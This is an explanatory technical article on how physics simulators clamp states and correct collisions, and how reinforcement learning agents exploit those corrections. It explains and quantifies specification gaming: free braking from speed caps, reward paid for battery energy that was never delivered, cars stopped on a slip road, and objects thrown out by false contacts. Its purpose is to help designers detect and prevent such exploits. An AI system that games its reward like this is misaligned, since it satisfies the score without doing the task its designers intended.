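# State clamping in physics simulators and how reinforcement learning exploits it

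## What is state clamping, and why do simulators do it?

State clamping is a technique used in physics simulators. After computing how the simulated objects move next, the simulator replaces any value outside its permitted range with the nearest value inside it. For example, a wheel that should spin at 140 radians per second spins at 100 instead, and a cart that should have rolled off the end of its track is placed at the end of the track. Simulators make other corrections too. They push apart solid bodies that overlap, keep joints within their range of movement, and return the whole scene to its starting state when the calculation fails. These corrections matter beyond simulator design because many robots and animated figures now learn to move in simulators, and for a learning program the corrections are part of how the world works.

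Much of that learning is reinforcement learning, in which a program, the agent, improves at a task by trial and error. *DeepMind Control Suite* (Tassa, Doron and colleagues, 2018) describes a set of practice tasks for such agents, including one with a two-legged runner called Cheetah. The state is the list of numbers that specify the simulated system at one moment, which for Cheetah are 18 positions and velocities. The action is the command that the agent sends at each step, which for Cheetah is six numbers. The reward is a number that scores the step. Cheetah's reward is its forward speed in metres per second divided by ten, up to a maximum of 1. The policy is the learned rule that maps what the agent observes to what it does. Training adjusts the policy to raise the sum of the rewards, usually counting later ones slightly less. That sum does not depend on whether the movement would be possible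 outside the computer.

### One step of a simulation

A simulator approximates the continuous motion of a real body by advancing it in fixed time steps, often of a few milliseconds. In theory, the tasks in the Control Suite follow a differential equation, ds/dt = f_c(s, a), where s is the state and a is the action. The computer approximates this equation with a discrete update, which Tassa and colleagues write as s_{t+h} = f(s_t, a_t), where h is the time step.

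In each time step of length h, the physics engine, the part of the simulator that handles motion, does roughly three things. First, it adds up the forces on each body (gravity, motors, contacts) and computes the change in velocity, which is hF/m for a total force F on a mass m. Second, it integrates, in the simplest case by adding h times the new velocity to the position. Third, it corrects errors in the resulting state.

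Suppose the bottom of a ball is 5 millimetres above the floor and the ball is falling at 2 metres per second, with a time step of 10 milliseconds. At the start of the step the ball touches nothing, so a simple engine computes no contact force. By the end of the step, the bottom of the ball is about 15 millimetres below the floor's surface. Real solids do not interpenetrate, so no law of motion covers this situation, and the engine needs its own rule for getting the ball out.

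Real engines separate the three stages less neatly. NVIDIA's PhysX, originally a physics engine for games, has a constraint solver that runs over all contacts and joints several times, adjusting velocities until the bodies approximately satisfy these constraints. According to *Rigid Body Dynamics*, a chapter of the PhysX manual, the solver also corrects overlaps during this process, so a body's reported velocity may not match the distance it has just moved.

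### What counts as a clamp

Write f for the physics and P for the correction. A simulator with a state clamp computes

s′ = P(f(s, a)),

where P leaves an allowed state alone and moves any other state to the nearest allowed one. For a single number x with lower limit l and upper limit u, this is P(x) = min(max(x, l), u).

Mountain car, a classic practice task in the Gymnasium library, has one of the simplest clamps. The car's position must stay between −1.2 and 0.6, and its speed may not exceed 0.07 per step. Without the clamp, a car at −1.19 with a velocity of −0.03 would move to about −1.22. The program puts it at −1.2 instead and, because the car was heading outwards, sets its velocity to zero. No wall exerts a force on the car, and its momentum disappears without being transferred to anything else in the simulated world.

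P leaves states inside the allowed range unchanged, so a designer who watches ordinary behaviour may never see the clamp act. Outside the range, P maps many states to one. For example, a car that hits the left edge fast and a car that hits it slowly end the step in exactly the same state. The agent receives only s′, not the output of f before clamping, so it learns the combined dynamics of f and P.

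Several other operations look like state clamping in code but limit something other than the state. Action clipping limits the command before the physics runs, so that s′ = f(s, clip(a)). Almost every task in the Control Suite keeps each action between −1 and 1. The suite's pendulum motor has one sixth of the strength needed to lift the mass from a standstill at the horizontal, so the agent has to swing it up in stages. Real motors have limited strength too. Observation clipping changes the numbers the agent reads but not the physics. The ceiling on Cheetah's reward doesn't limit its speed. A runner at 12 metres per second still covers 12 metres in each simulated second, but earns no more than it would at 10.

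A modelled contact force is the hardest of these to tell from a clamp, since both stop a body at a surface. The force is part of f, and it acts over time on both bodies in opposite directions. MuJoCo, the engine under the Control Suite, treats contacts this way. DeepMind's *Overview* of the engine describes its constraints as inherently soft, meaning that a harder push against one always produces a larger acceleration. The drawback is that objects that should stay put creep slowly. A fair test is whether the body's lost momentum went to another body or the ground, as it does with a modelled force, or vanished because the simulator overwrote the state.

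Five kinds of correction recur in the engines and practice tasks. The velocity caps in the table are defaults from NVIDIA's rigid-body header file (copyright through 2021).

| Kind | What it changes | A real setting | Does it pick the nearest allowed value? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Velocity cap | Linear or angular velocity | PhysX: maximum angular velocity 100; maximum linear velocity equal to the largest 32-bit number, so in effect no cap | Yes |
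| Position bound | Position, sometimes velocity with it | Gymnasium's mountain car: position from −1.2 to 0.6, velocity zero at the left edge | Yes |
| Joint limit | Angle or extension of a joint | MuJoCo: a range for each joint, with adjustable softness | Only if the limit is hard; a soft limit is a force |
| Collision correction | Positions of overlapping bodies | PhysX: four position iterations and one velocity iteration per step | Approximately |
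| Reset or relocation | The whole state, or the place of one body | MuJoCo: a reset restores the model's reference pose | No; it picks a fixed or chosen state |

So only the first two rows are state clamps in the strict sense. NVIDIA notes that PhysX applies its velocity cap before the solver runs, so a body can briefly exceed it. A collision, for example, may leave a body spinning above the limit until the next step slows it down. The default cap is 100 radians per second, or about 16 turns per second. A small drone's propeller turns several times faster than that, so a modeller can reach the cap when simulating ordinary hardware.

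PhysX also has something like a clamp at low speeds, called sleeping. When a body's kinetic energy stays below a threshold for long enough, the engine holds its velocity at zero and stops simulating it until something disturbs it. NVIDIA says the purpose is to save computing resources.

How much correcting a joint needs depends on how the engine describes the body. Engines that come from games have tended to give each rigid part six numbers, three for position and three for orientation, and to treat a hinge as a constraint that the solver must keep enforcing. Errors build up, the parts drift out of line, and the solver pulls them back. MuJoCo stores the angle of the hinge instead, so the two halves of an elbow cannot separate, because no variable represents a gap between them (Erez, Tassa and Todorov, *Simulation Tools for Model-Based Robotics*, 2015). The elbow can still bend too far, and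 MuJoCo handles this with soft constraints. Google DeepMind's *Overview*, a newer edition of the MuJoCo manual, lists joint limits among the things that the engine's one solver handles together with contacts. MuJoCo therefore applies a force to an over-bent elbow, whereas a simulator with a hard limit might simply overwrite the angle.

Resets and relocations fit the definition of state clamping least well. MuJoCo automatically returns to its starting state when its numbers become invalid, and that state may be far from the one the agent had reached. Programmers can also relocate bodies deliberately. PhysX has a function that places a body at any position, and NVIDIA warns that a scripted body moved this way passes through anything in its path.

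### Why engineers add them

The trouble starts with the time step. Take a one-kilogram block on a stiff spring, one that gives about a tenth of a millimetre under the block's weight. Such a block vibrates at ω ≈ 300 radians per second. MuJoCo's default method of integration, semi-implicit Euler, updates the velocity first and then uses the new velocity to update the position x:

v′ = v − hω²x

x′ = x + hv′

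The computed motion stays bounded only while hω is less than 2. With a time step of 5 milliseconds, hω is 1.5 and the block vibrates harmlessly. With a step of 10 milliseconds, hω is 3, and each step multiplies the displacement by about seven and flips its sign. After ten steps, or a tenth of a second of simulated time, a displacement of a hundredth of a millimetre grows to more than two kilometres. Springs like this also appear in practice, since older robotics engines modelled contact with springs and dampers. Google DeepMind says the drawback of that approach is that it needs very small time steps.

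Engineers call this divergence. According to DeepMind, it is endemic to physics simulation and usually suggests that the time step is too large for the integration method. It can also happen when two bodies start out overlapping, because a large repulsive force may fling them apart. In PhysX, strong forces applied to a jointed body at its resonant frequency can increase the velocities until the solver no longer holds the joints together.

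Users can address the instability itself by shortening the time step or choosing a more stable integrator, and DeepMind recommends both. But halving the step doubles the computation for the same stretch of simulated time, and reinforcement learning needs a great deal of simulated time. DeepMind therefore advises that a model tuned for speed should use the longest step that does not diverge. Such a model will usually still diverge under extreme conditions, and an occasional failure can even be a sign of good tuning. Capping velocity takes one comparison per body. The cap does not make the simulation accurate in extreme cases, but it stops one body's bad value from spreading to every body it touches. NVIDIA similarly caps spin because very fast rotation introduces errors into the engine's internal computations.

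Games pushed the compromise further. A game has to run in real time, must not fall apart in front of the player, and needs only to look right. Erez and colleagues compared five engines and described the game engines among them as known for giving up physical accuracy to gain stability, by artificial damping or by more drastic means. At the time PhysX and Havok, another game engine, left out Coriolis forces, which affect how rotating bodies turn and tumble. (PhysX has since made these gyroscopic effects an option, and NVIDIA still advises that many scenes can do without them, for speed and stability.)

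To compare the engines, the researchers ran each one with a tiny step of 1/64 of a millisecond to obtain a reference path. They then ran short pieces of the same motion with steps of up to 32 milliseconds and measured how far the bodies strayed from the reference. PhysX and Havok strayed furthest. But the other two game-style engines, ODE and Bullet, became unstable at longer steps in a test where a simulated hand had to hold a capsule while its arm swung about. The hand kept its grip in every engine if the step was short enough. The longest step that worked was 16 milliseconds for MuJoCo, 2 for PhysX, 1/4 for ODE and 1/32 for Bullet.

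These figures call for some caution. Erez, Tassa and Todorov disclose that they developed MuJoCo, and they leave open whether better tuning would have helped the other engines. The versions tested are more than ten years old. The tests also measured each engine as a whole, so they don't isolate the effect of clamps. They do support the general point that an engine can keep running at a long time step while simulating, in effect, different physics from what its equations describe.

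This hardly matters in a game, but it matters a good deal when a program is searching for the motion with the highest score. Emo Todorov built MuJoCo for research that runs a simulator inside such a search. In the manual for its early versions, he explained that this use places strict demands on accuracy and stability because "optimizers automatically search for loopholes in the physics". Tassa and colleagues trace this observation to Karl Sims, who wrote in 1994 that any bug that leaks energy, even a rounding error, will inevitably be found and exploited. They call it Sims' Law. Sims bred his virtual creatures by evolutionary search, which keeps and varies the best-scoring candidates, rather than by reinforcement learning, but in both methods a score alone decides which behaviour survives.

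Specification gaming means scoring well on the stated objective in a way its designer did not intend. A runner that gains its speed from a simulator error has met the objective as written, and nobody could tell from its score that anything is wrong.

A clamp is usually a deliberate design choice, although some of the cases below can fairly be called bugs, the word Sims used. NVIDIA chose 100 as the default, documented it, and gave users a function to change it. A clamp is harder to deal with than a coding mistake because removing it to stop an agent from exploiting it may bring back the numerical error it was meant to contain.

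## How can an agent profit from a clamp?

An agent profits from a clamp when it can collect more total reward from the corrected state P(x) onwards than from x, the state that the physics produced. It can also profit if the program computes the reward from x but continues the simulation from P(x). Speed caps and position bounds only remove energy (pushing overlapping bodies apart can add it), but losing energy at the right moment can increase the reward substantially.

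### Free braking

A hypothetical cart weighs 10 kilograms and runs on a level track without friction. Its motor pushes forwards or backwards with a force of up to 20 newtons, so its speed can change by up to 2 metres per second every second. The simulator caps the speed at 2 metres per second.

If the agent holds full throttle for 5 seconds from a standstill, the cart reaches the cap after 1 second, having covered 1 metre, and covers another 8 metres in the remaining 4 seconds. Without the cap, it would keep accelerating. A cart braking at rate b from speed v stops in a distance of v²/2b, which here is 4/4 = 1 metre.

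| After 5 seconds of full throttle | With the cap | Without the cap |
|---|---|---|
| Distance covered | 9 m | 25 m |
| Speed | 2 m/s | 10 m/s |
| Momentum | 20 kg·m/s | 100 kg·m/s |
| Work done by the motor | 180 J | 500 J |
| Kinetic energy | 20 J | 500 J |
| Further distance needed to stop | 1 m | 25 m |

In both columns the motor pushes with 20 newtons for 5 seconds, which should give the cart 100 kg·m/s of momentum. The capped cart has 20, so the simulator has deleted 80. The motor put 180 joules of energy into the capped cart and 20 remain, so the cap deleted 160. The capped cart ends with 480 joules less than the uncapped one, and the other 320 joules of that difference are work the motor never did, because the same force does less work on a cart that travels less far.

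With a time step of 10 milliseconds, this happens over about 400 steps. In each step, the motor adds 0.02 metres per second and the cap removes it. The cap acts like a brake that always exactly cancels the motor's push, never overheats and carries no penalty for the agent.

Suppose the agent's task is to stop at a mark 10 metres away as soon as possible. With the cap, the best policy is to hold full throttle for 9 metres and then brake, which stops the cart at the mark after 6 seconds. Without the cap, a cart following the same policy is moving at 6 metres per second when it starts to brake. It needs another 9 metres to stop, so it ends up 8 metres past the mark. The agent never learned when to brake from speeds above 2 metres per second because it never reached them in training.

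On this level track, the cap doesn't make the agent faster. An uncapped cart could accelerate for 5 metres, brake for 5 metres and finish in about 4.5 seconds. The cap does let the agent be careless with the throttle. The agent gains much more where speed is dangerous, for example on a slope that drops 20 metres. An uncapped cart rolling freely would reach the bottom at about 20 metres per second, but the capped cart arrives at 2 metres per second without braking, because the simulator has deleted more than 1,900 joules along the way. If the reward penalises crashes or brake wear, rolling freely down the slope becomes the best thing to do.

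### Free information

An agent can also use a position bound to find out its state. Because the bound maps many states to one, an agent that has just hit it knows its state exactly, even if it had only a rough idea a moment before.

Mountain car, the practice task whose clamp the previous section described, shows how useful such a state can be. The car starts near the bottom of a valley and has to reach a flag on the right-hand hill. Richard Sutton, in *Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, an early paper on learning tasks of this kind, explains that the engine is too weak to drive straight up the slope, so the car must first move away from the goal. According to Gymnasium's *Mountain Car* page, each step costs one point until the car reaches position 0.5, and the car moves by

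v′ = v + 0.001u − 0.0025 cos(3x)

x′ = x + v′

where x is the position, v is the velocity per step, and u is −1, 0 or 1 for reverse, no throttle or forward. The program also clamps both variables.

From a standstill at the bottom of the valley, near −0.52, full forward throttle carries the car only to about −0.24, where it stalls. From the left wall it does far better. After hitting the wall the car has x = −1.2 and v = 0. If one treats the steps as continuous time, the acceleration under full throttle is 0.001 − 0.0025 cos(3x). Adding this up over the distance travelled gives half the square of the speed:

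½v² = 0.001(x + 1.2) − (0.0025/3)(sin 3x − sin(−3.6))

At the flag, where x = 0.5, the first term is 0.00170 and the second is 0.00046, which leaves ½v² ≈ 0.00124, or a speed of about 0.05 per step. The car neither stalls nor reaches the speed cap on the way. The formula gives a top speed of about 0.062 near x = −0.39, just past the bottom of the valley, where the slope is still gentle. The speed then falls to a low of about 0.049 near x = 0.39, further up the right-hand hill. The actual step-by-step update agrees closely with this continuous approximation: starting from the wall, the car passes x = 0.5 on the 39th step at a speed of 0.050.

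An agent at the wall can therefore hold the throttle forward for 39 steps and ignore its sensors. Knowing its state at the wall helps little in the standard task, because the agent reads its exact position and velocity at every step. The car doesn't need the height of the wall either, since full throttle succeeds from any standstill to the left of about −0.85. The clamp is more useful in a variant that hides the velocity. In the middle of the valley, the car could be moving either way at almost any permitted speed, and the right command depends on its velocity. At a reading of exactly −1.2, the velocity can only be zero, so any errors in the agent's earlier estimate of its speed no longer matter.

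Gymnasium describes the collisions at both ends as inelastic, with the velocity set to zero. The code for the continuous-throttle version, credited to Olivier Sigaud, clips the position at both ends but sets the velocity to zero only if the car is at the left bound and moving left. OCaml's *package fehu*, a port of the three-command version, has the same rule. The difference has no effect with the standard settings, because the right bound is at 0.6 and the car can move at most 0.07 per step, so it ends the episode before it can reach that bound.

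The left wall is thus part of the task as its designers specified it, and an agent that backs into it is not cheating. Some real machines similarly find their zero position by driving a moving part against an end stop. They usually do it slowly because a fast impact would cause a rebound and wear out the stop, neither of which happens to the simulated car and wall.

### Mismatched accounting

The reward can be wrong even when the clamp itself is right. As an illustration, take a battery that holds 1 kilowatt-hour (kWh) and an agent that sells its energy for 30 cents per kWh. The agent asks to sell 5 kWh. With c for the charge and a for the amount requested, the simulator computes

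c′ = max(0, c − a),

so the charge falls from 1 to 0 and stops there. That's what a real battery would do. But suppose the programmer wrote the reward as the price times the request, p × a. The agent then earns 1.50 euros for energy worth 30 cents.

The agent can repeat this an hour later. The battery is now empty, but each further request for 5 kWh earns another 1.50 euros. After 24 hours the agent has earned 36 euros for selling 120 kWh, although the battery has delivered only 1 kWh. The simulator records the charge correctly throughout, but it bases the reward on the energy requested instead of the energy delivered. The fix is to pay for the actual change in charge, p × (c − c′), which earns the agent 30 cents in the first hour and nothing afterwards.

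The energy-control literature doesn't seem to document a trained agent earning money this way. That is weak evidence that it never happens, since a programmer who sees an empty battery making a profit will probably fix the reward and not write about it. The literature does describe several designs that guard against related mistakes. *An application of reinforcement learning to residential energy storage under real-time pricing* (2021) describes an agent that can try to discharge an empty home battery, which leaves the charge level unchanged. The agent's reward is the change in the value of everything it owns, including the stored energy, so a request that moves no energy earns nothing.

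Other designers add a penalty. In *Explainable Data-driven Deep Reinforcement Learning Methods for Optimal Energy Management in Buildings* (2026), the program replaces an impossible charging or discharging command with an idle step and subtracts a penalty from the reward. *SafeOR-Gym* (2025), a collection of practice problems in industrial planning, includes a power grid with batteries. Its program clips both the state variables and the commands, records how far each was out of range, and penalizes the excess. *A Reinforcement Learning Approach for Optimal Control in Microgrids* (2025) adds a penalty term for commands that break the battery's limits, multiplied by a weight λ that the designer chooses.

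A penalty is a less reliable fix than tying the reward to the change in charge, which pays nothing for excess kWh at any price. Suppose the reward still pays the price p for every kWh requested but subtracts a fine of λ for each kWh beyond what the battery holds. Overselling then remains profitable whenever p is above λ. At an ordinary price of 30 cents, a fine of 20 cents leaves the agent 10 cents ahead on each excess kWh. A fine of 40 cents stops overselling at that price, but not in an hour when the price rises to 60 cents.

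### Why training finds these gains

None of this requires an agent to understand that a simulator has a flaw. Many reinforcement learning methods improve a policy by following the policy gradient, an estimate of how the expected return (the sum of rewards) changes as one adjusts the policy's parameters θ. In its basic form the estimate is

∇J(θ) = E[Σ ∇ log π(a_t | s_t) · G_t],

where π(a_t | s_t) is the probability that the policy gives to the action it took at step t, and G_t is the sum of the rewards that followed. In words, the method tries actions, sees what they earned, and makes the better-paid ones more likely. The formula contains no term for how the simulator arrived at the next state. A reward that depended on a clamp counts exactly as much as any other.

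In the battery example, suppose the battery holds 1 kWh and the policy draws its request from a normal distribution with mean μ and a standard deviation of 0.5 kWh. Under the careless reward, raising μ by a small amount raises the expected income by p times that amount, however large μ already is, so training pushes the request up to whatever limit the designer has set on the command. Under the correct reward, a higher request increases income only when the draw is below 1 kWh. The gradient is therefore p multiplied by the probability of such a draw, which is half when μ is 1 kWh and about 2% when μ is 2 kWh.

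This flat region can also hurt an agent. Once every plausible request lies beyond the clamp, small changes to the policy don't change the outcome, so training gets no signal about how to adjust the policy. *Time-Varying Constraint-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Energy Storage Control* (2024) addresses storage that gets stuck completely full or empty. It adds a training objective that teaches the policy which range of charging and discharging is feasible at each time. This approach made better use of the storage than giving negative rewards for commands outside that range.

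Some gains don't affect the reward until the agent reaches them, so the reward can't guide it there. In mountain car, every step gives a reward of −1 until the car reaches the flag, so the rewards in an unsuccessful episode don't show the agent where the wall or the goal is. In the mountain-car run that Sutton plotted, the agent took no deliberately random actions. It started with a value estimate of zero for everything it had not tried. Because each step gave −1, familiar actions soon looked worse than unfamiliar ones, and the agent kept moving to new states until it found the goal. The same process will take an agent to the edges of the state space, where the clamps are. One lucky visit is enough if the reward is high, because the learning rule then makes the agent more likely to return.

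In the Interconnects blog post *Setting ourselves up for exploitation*, the researcher Nathan Lambert writes that an optimizer "only sees the world it is in" and its means of acting on that world. He also observes that compressing a goal into a single number gives every quantity outside that number a weight of zero. In the cart example, conservation of momentum has zero weight.

If agents can find useful clamps by searching, we would expect stronger agents to find them more often. The best-known early test of a similar idea, *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022), used flawed rewards rather than flawed physics. Pan and his colleagues built nine deliberately imperfect rewards across four simulated tasks: traffic control, epidemic response, insulin dosing and the Atari game Riverraid. They trained agents on each imperfect reward, then scored them on the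 true objective. To vary the agents' capability, they mainly changed the size of the neural networks, by a factor of between a hundred and ten thousand depending on the task. In narrower checks, they also varied training time, the precision of the agent's actions and the quality of its observations.

More capable agents often scored higher on the imperfect reward and lower on the true one. The true reward fell in five of the nine cases. In four of those five, Pan and colleagues saw what they call a phase transition, in which a slightly larger network switches to a different kind of behaviour and the true reward drops sharply. In one traffic task, the agent controlled cars joining a motorway. The designers wanted short journeys but rewarded high average speed. Smaller networks learned to merge, which slowed the other traffic a little. Larger ones stopped their cars on the slip road. This raised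 the average speed because the many cars already on the motorway kept moving fast, but the stopped cars made no progress.

Riverraid comes closest to a simulator exploit. In that game, the agent received an imperfect reward for keeping its plane alive while shooting as little as possible. Some agents found a bug that holds the plane at the start of the level while the game runs on, so they collected the survival reward without flying. Pan and colleagues describe the bug's effect but not its cause, so it may or may not involve a clamp. They also don't link it to larger networks, which generally flew better on this task and got higher true scores.

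The experiments support only a tendency, and only for rewards that researchers misdesigned on purpose. Extending the result to clamps is an inference, though a reasonable one. A clamp that deletes momentum, like a reward that measures the wrong speed, can let the agent earn reward for behavior the designer didn't want, and an agent that searches better is more likely to find that behavior. Because of the phase transitions, a small network that never exploits a clamp is poor evidence that a larger one won't.

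### When a clamp does no harm

Most clamps probably never matter. The simplest reason is that the agent rarely reaches them. If a policy triggers a clamp in a fraction q of its episodes, and the best and worst possible episode scores differ by R points, then removing the clamp changes that policy's average score by at most q × R. This is because, given the same random numbers, every episode that doesn't trigger the clamp is identical with or without it. For example, if the clamp acts in one episode in a thousand and R is 1,000 points, it changes the average by at most 1 point.

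The acrobot, another of Sutton's practice tasks, is a two-link figure that hangs from a bar like a gymnast and has to swing its feet above the bar using a weak motor at its middle joint. Sutton limits the angular velocity of the first joint to 4π radians per second, or two full turns per second, and that of the second to 9π. The first limit looks harmless because an agent is unlikely to reach it. With Sutton's masses and lengths, an acrobot that fell from fully upright with its body straight would pass the bottom at about 4.2 radians per second, a third of that limit. Reaching the limit with a straight body would take about nine times as much energy as the fall provides. The trial also ends as soon as the feet are high enough, so an agent has no reason to keep building up speed. An acrobot that whips its legs around could spin its middle joint faster, so this calculation doesn't show whether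 it could reach the second limit.

However, the bound q × R applies to one fixed policy, and training changes the policy. An agent that never reaches the cap before training may spend most of its time there once it has learned the task, so the relevant q is that of the policy at the end of training.

A clamp can also be harmless if reaching it loses the agent more reward than it gains. The capped cart wastes 160 joules by pushing against its limit. If the reward subtracts enough for the energy used, the agent will ease off the throttle as soon as it reaches 2 metres per second, and the cap will have no effect. In mountain car, each step loses a point, so an agent that can see its velocity will go to the wall only if the longer run-up saves more steps than the trip there takes. This protection depends on the exact numbers in the reward, as the battery penalties showed, so a designer who later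 lowers the energy penalty may bring the exploit back without changing the simulator.

The last and best reason for a clamp is that the real hardware has the same limit. An empty battery delivers nothing, so the clamp on its charge is a faithful model, and it was exploitable only because the reward was carelessly designed. It is less clear whether the cart's speed cap is faithful. Many electric motors push less hard the faster they turn, and one of these might produce no force at 2 metres per second. On level ground, a cart with such a motor would level off near that speed, as the capped one does, although no momentum would disappear. On a downhill slope, gravity would carry the real cart past 2 metres per second, while the simulated cart would stay at the cap. A real speed limiter that applies the brakes could hold the cart back, but it would need force and distance, which also limits what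 a safety layer can do. A clamp that matches the hardware in one situation may therefore still be exploitable in another, and training will favour the second situation if it yields more reward.

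## How can collision correction give an agent free energy?

Collision correction can add energy to a simulation because the solver sets the speed at which overlapping bodies separate. If it removes the whole overlap within one time step, that speed depends on the depth of the overlap, not on how hard anything pushed the bodies.

### From overlap to speed

Suppose two bodies end a time step overlapping by a depth d (engineers call the overlap a penetration). To separate them within the next step, of length h, the solver has to give them a relative speed of

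v = d/h

along the contact normal, the direction at right angles to the touching surfaces. For an overlap of 21.5 millimetres and a step of 4 milliseconds, that is 0.0215/0.004, or about 5.4 metres per second. An object that leaves the floor at this speed rises about 1.5 metres. If it has mass m and the floor doesn't move, it has gained a kinetic energy of ½m(d/h)². The formula has no term for the work that went into making the overlap.

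Ordinary collisions don't create energy this way. The falling ball in the first section hit the floor at 2 metres per second and ended a 10-millisecond step 15 millimetres deep. Removing that overlap in one step sends the ball up at 1.5 metres per second, slower than it came down. In general, a body moving at speed v can sink to a depth d of at most vh into another in one step of length h, so the correction speed, d/h, is at most v.

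An overlap yields free energy when it is deeper than that. This can happen if a program creates or places one body inside another, or if a strong force presses bodies together over many steps and the solver fails to hold them apart. In PhysX, for example, programmers can script a body's path. NVIDIA notes that nothing pushes back on such a body, so it can squeeze an ordinary object deep into a wall. Shortening the time step mid-simulation has a similar effect. Correcting a 20-millimetre overlap in one step takes a separation speed of 2 metres per second with a 10-millisecond step but 20 metres per second with a 1-millisecond step, which is a hundred times the energy. The collision detector may also report an overlap that isn't there.

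The correction pushes the two bodies in opposite directions, so unlike a speed cap, it conserves their momentum, as a real contact force does. But it can return more energy than the bodies brought to the contact or stored in it, which a real contact force cannot do.

### Hard and soft contact

One way engines can make the correction gentler is to remove only a fraction β of the overlap per step, so that the separating speed is βd/h. Engineers call this Baumgarte stabilization and β the error-reduction factor. With β = 0.2, the 21.5-millimetre overlap produces a speed of about 1.1 metres per second instead of 5.4, and a twenty-fifth of the energy. However, the bodies stay overlapped for longer, with about a tenth of the original depth remaining after ten steps.

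PhysX treats contact as a hard constraint, so it tries to remove the overlap within the step. It also tries not to leave the bodies with the separation speed. The solver's position iterations add the overlap to the velocity equation as a bias, and the resulting velocities move the bodies. Its velocity iterations then solve the equation again without the bias, and the bodies carry the new velocities into the next step. In principle, this moves an object out of a wall and leaves it at rest.

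In practice some of the speed can remain. NVIDIA's *Best Practices Guide* has an entry headed "Overlapping objects explode", which explains that resolving a penetration in a single step can lead to large velocities. NVIDIA suggests more velocity iterations, which reduce the injected energy, and a depenetration limit, the highest speed at which the solver may separate overlapping bodies. With a limit v_max, the separating speed becomes

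v = min(βd/h, v_max).

Game engines also let developers limit how fast overlapping bodies are pushed apart. According to Unity's reference page *Physics defaultMaxDepenetrationVelocity*, a very high limit can make the simulation unstable, and a very low one can leave the bodies stuck in each other. Epic Games' Unreal Engine page *SetMaxDepenetrationVelocity* describes a limit for objects that start out overlapping or teleport into an overlap. If the limit is zero, objects that start out overlapping can go to sleep where they are instead of popping apart.

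For its soft contacts, MuJoCo computes a target acceleration, kd − bv, where v is the speed at which the bodies are already separating and k and b are the stiffness and damping of a virtual spring. MuJoCo's *Modeling*, the manual's guide to building models, gives the spring a default time constant τ of 20 milliseconds and critical damping, so that it settles without bouncing. For one ideal contact that starts at rest, k is about 1/τ² and b about 2/τ, and the separating speed peaks at

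v_max = d/(eτ),

where e ≈ 2.718. For 21.5 millimetres this is 0.4 metres per second, less than a thirteenth of what one-step removal gives. To avoid the instability of stiff springs, MuJoCo also raises any time constant shorter than two time steps, unless the user turns this check off. In return for the softness, objects sink slightly into whatever they rest on. With the default settings, gravity holds them a few tenths of a millimetre deep.

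The spring also keeps better track of energy. An agent that presses its foot into a soft floor has to do work against the spring, which, apart from numerical error, gives back no more than that. A hard constraint has no such store, so the energy it releases needn't match the work that went in. The spring can still create energy if an object simply starts out inside the floor, since nobody did the work of compressing it. (The difference is partly a matter of settings, because PhysX has offered an optional spring-and-damper contact since version 5.1.)

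### A can thrown out of a basket

The most detailed measurements of this effect come from *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a study of robot benchmarks, which are standard sets of simulated tasks for comparing policies. The team noticed that a policy would sometimes put an object in the right place and the simulator would then throw it out. They built an auditing tool, SimuGuard, to find out why.

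SimuGuard records the motor commands, the position and velocity of every body, and the contacts at every physics step. It looks for an object that recently touched something and then changes speed by at least 0.35 metres per second within one 4-millisecond step. The object must also be moving faster than 0.5 metres per second and travel at least 4 centimetres. The tool discards the event if a fall could explain the speed, or if the object was riding on something the robot pushed. The researchers call the remaining events contact artifacts.

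SimuGuard then replays the episode. PhysX can't restore a saved state exactly once bodies touch, so the tool rebuilds the scene from its random seed and repeats every recorded command from the first step. In one check, it reproduced 96 failed episodes, 2.4 million steps in total, bit for bit. Zhou and colleagues could therefore change one setting shortly before an artifact and attribute any difference in the outcome to that change.

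The main test bed was RoboTwin 2.0, a set of 50 tasks for a two-armed robot, simulated in PhysX. In one episode, a policy called LingBot-VA lowered a 10-gram can into a basket and let go. Within one step, the can's speed rose from 0.2 to 22 metres per second, with no part of the robot touching it. The can flew out of the basket, and the benchmark recorded a failure. The can had gained 2.4 joules, enough to lift it about 24 metres.

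PhysX reported the can as 27.5 millimetres deep in the basket wall when the two pieces were actually 21 millimetres apart. Across 99 artifacts in this task, the median reported overlap was 21.5 millimetres, although the can moved less than a millimetre in the step where the overlap appeared. The median change in velocity was 4.36 metres per second, fairly close to the 5.4 given by dividing the overlap by the timestep (d/h).

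However, an object can move faster than the formula predicts. For an overlap of 27.5 millimetres, the formula gives 6.9 metres per second, less than a third of the speed the can reached. One possible reason is that PhysX's newer solver divides each step into as many substeps as there are position iterations, so it could clear an overlap in less than a full step. In the tests described below, the can did fly faster when the solver used more iterations.

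The false overlap came from a routine that finds the closest points of two shapes by building triangles from their corners. PhysX 5.3.1, the version in RoboTwin, treats a triangle as having no area if

|ab × ac|² ≤ 2⁻²³,

where ab and ac are two of its sides in metres. The left-hand side is the square of twice the triangle's area. The threshold doesn't scale with the size of the objects, so even a right-angled triangle with two sides of 1.8 centimetres fails the test. The small pieces that make up a thin basket wall produce such triangles. The search then stops early and returns the wrong points, and the engine can pick the far side of a piece as the contact surface. It reports the gap between the pieces plus the thickness of one of them as an overlap.

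PhysX 5.4.0 has a far smaller threshold, 2⁻⁴⁶. Zhou and colleagues fed the recorded positions of 20 false contacts to the collision code. All 20 recurred with the old threshold and none with the new one, while four genuine contacts kept their depth. They then changed only this constant in the simulator and ran RoboTwin's own scripted demonstrations, which use the exact position of every object. On the can task, the number of demonstrations with an artifact fell from 18 to 1 in 60 attempts.

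This is strong evidence for the cause on RoboTwin, but the same fix won't work everywhere. Two other PhysX benchmarks, RoboDojo and RoboLab, detect collisions on a graphics processor, and the researchers found similar false contacts in both that this threshold doesn't explain. On two MuJoCo benchmarks, they found artifacts in only 7 of 700 episodes, none involving speeds above 1.6 metres per second.

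Real overlaps can also throw objects. In a standard test scene, a heavy cube lands on a light one. With a 2-millisecond step in PhysX, the overlap reached 32 millimetres and the light cube left at 63 metres per second, nearly five times the speed any fall in the scene could produce. Changing the threshold made no difference. Nothing moved faster than a fall would explain in MuJoCo or in Rigid IPC, a slower type of simulator that guarantees that no step ends with bodies intersecting.

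### How each setting changes the throw

To test the removal of overlaps separately from their detection, the researchers placed the can in the basket at rest, without a robot, in 300 poses. Nearly all the poses had a real overlap of at least 5 millimetres. In the table, a can counts as thrown if it reached at least 1 metre per second and moved at least 4 centimetres.

| Engine and setting | Cans thrown | Exit speed | Distance |
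|---|---|---|---|
| PhysX, RoboTwin's settings | 91% | 8.77 m/s | 155 cm |
| PhysX, can ten times heavier | 90% | 6.86 m/s | 73 cm |
| PhysX, more solver iterations | 90% | 16.78 m/s | 200 cm |
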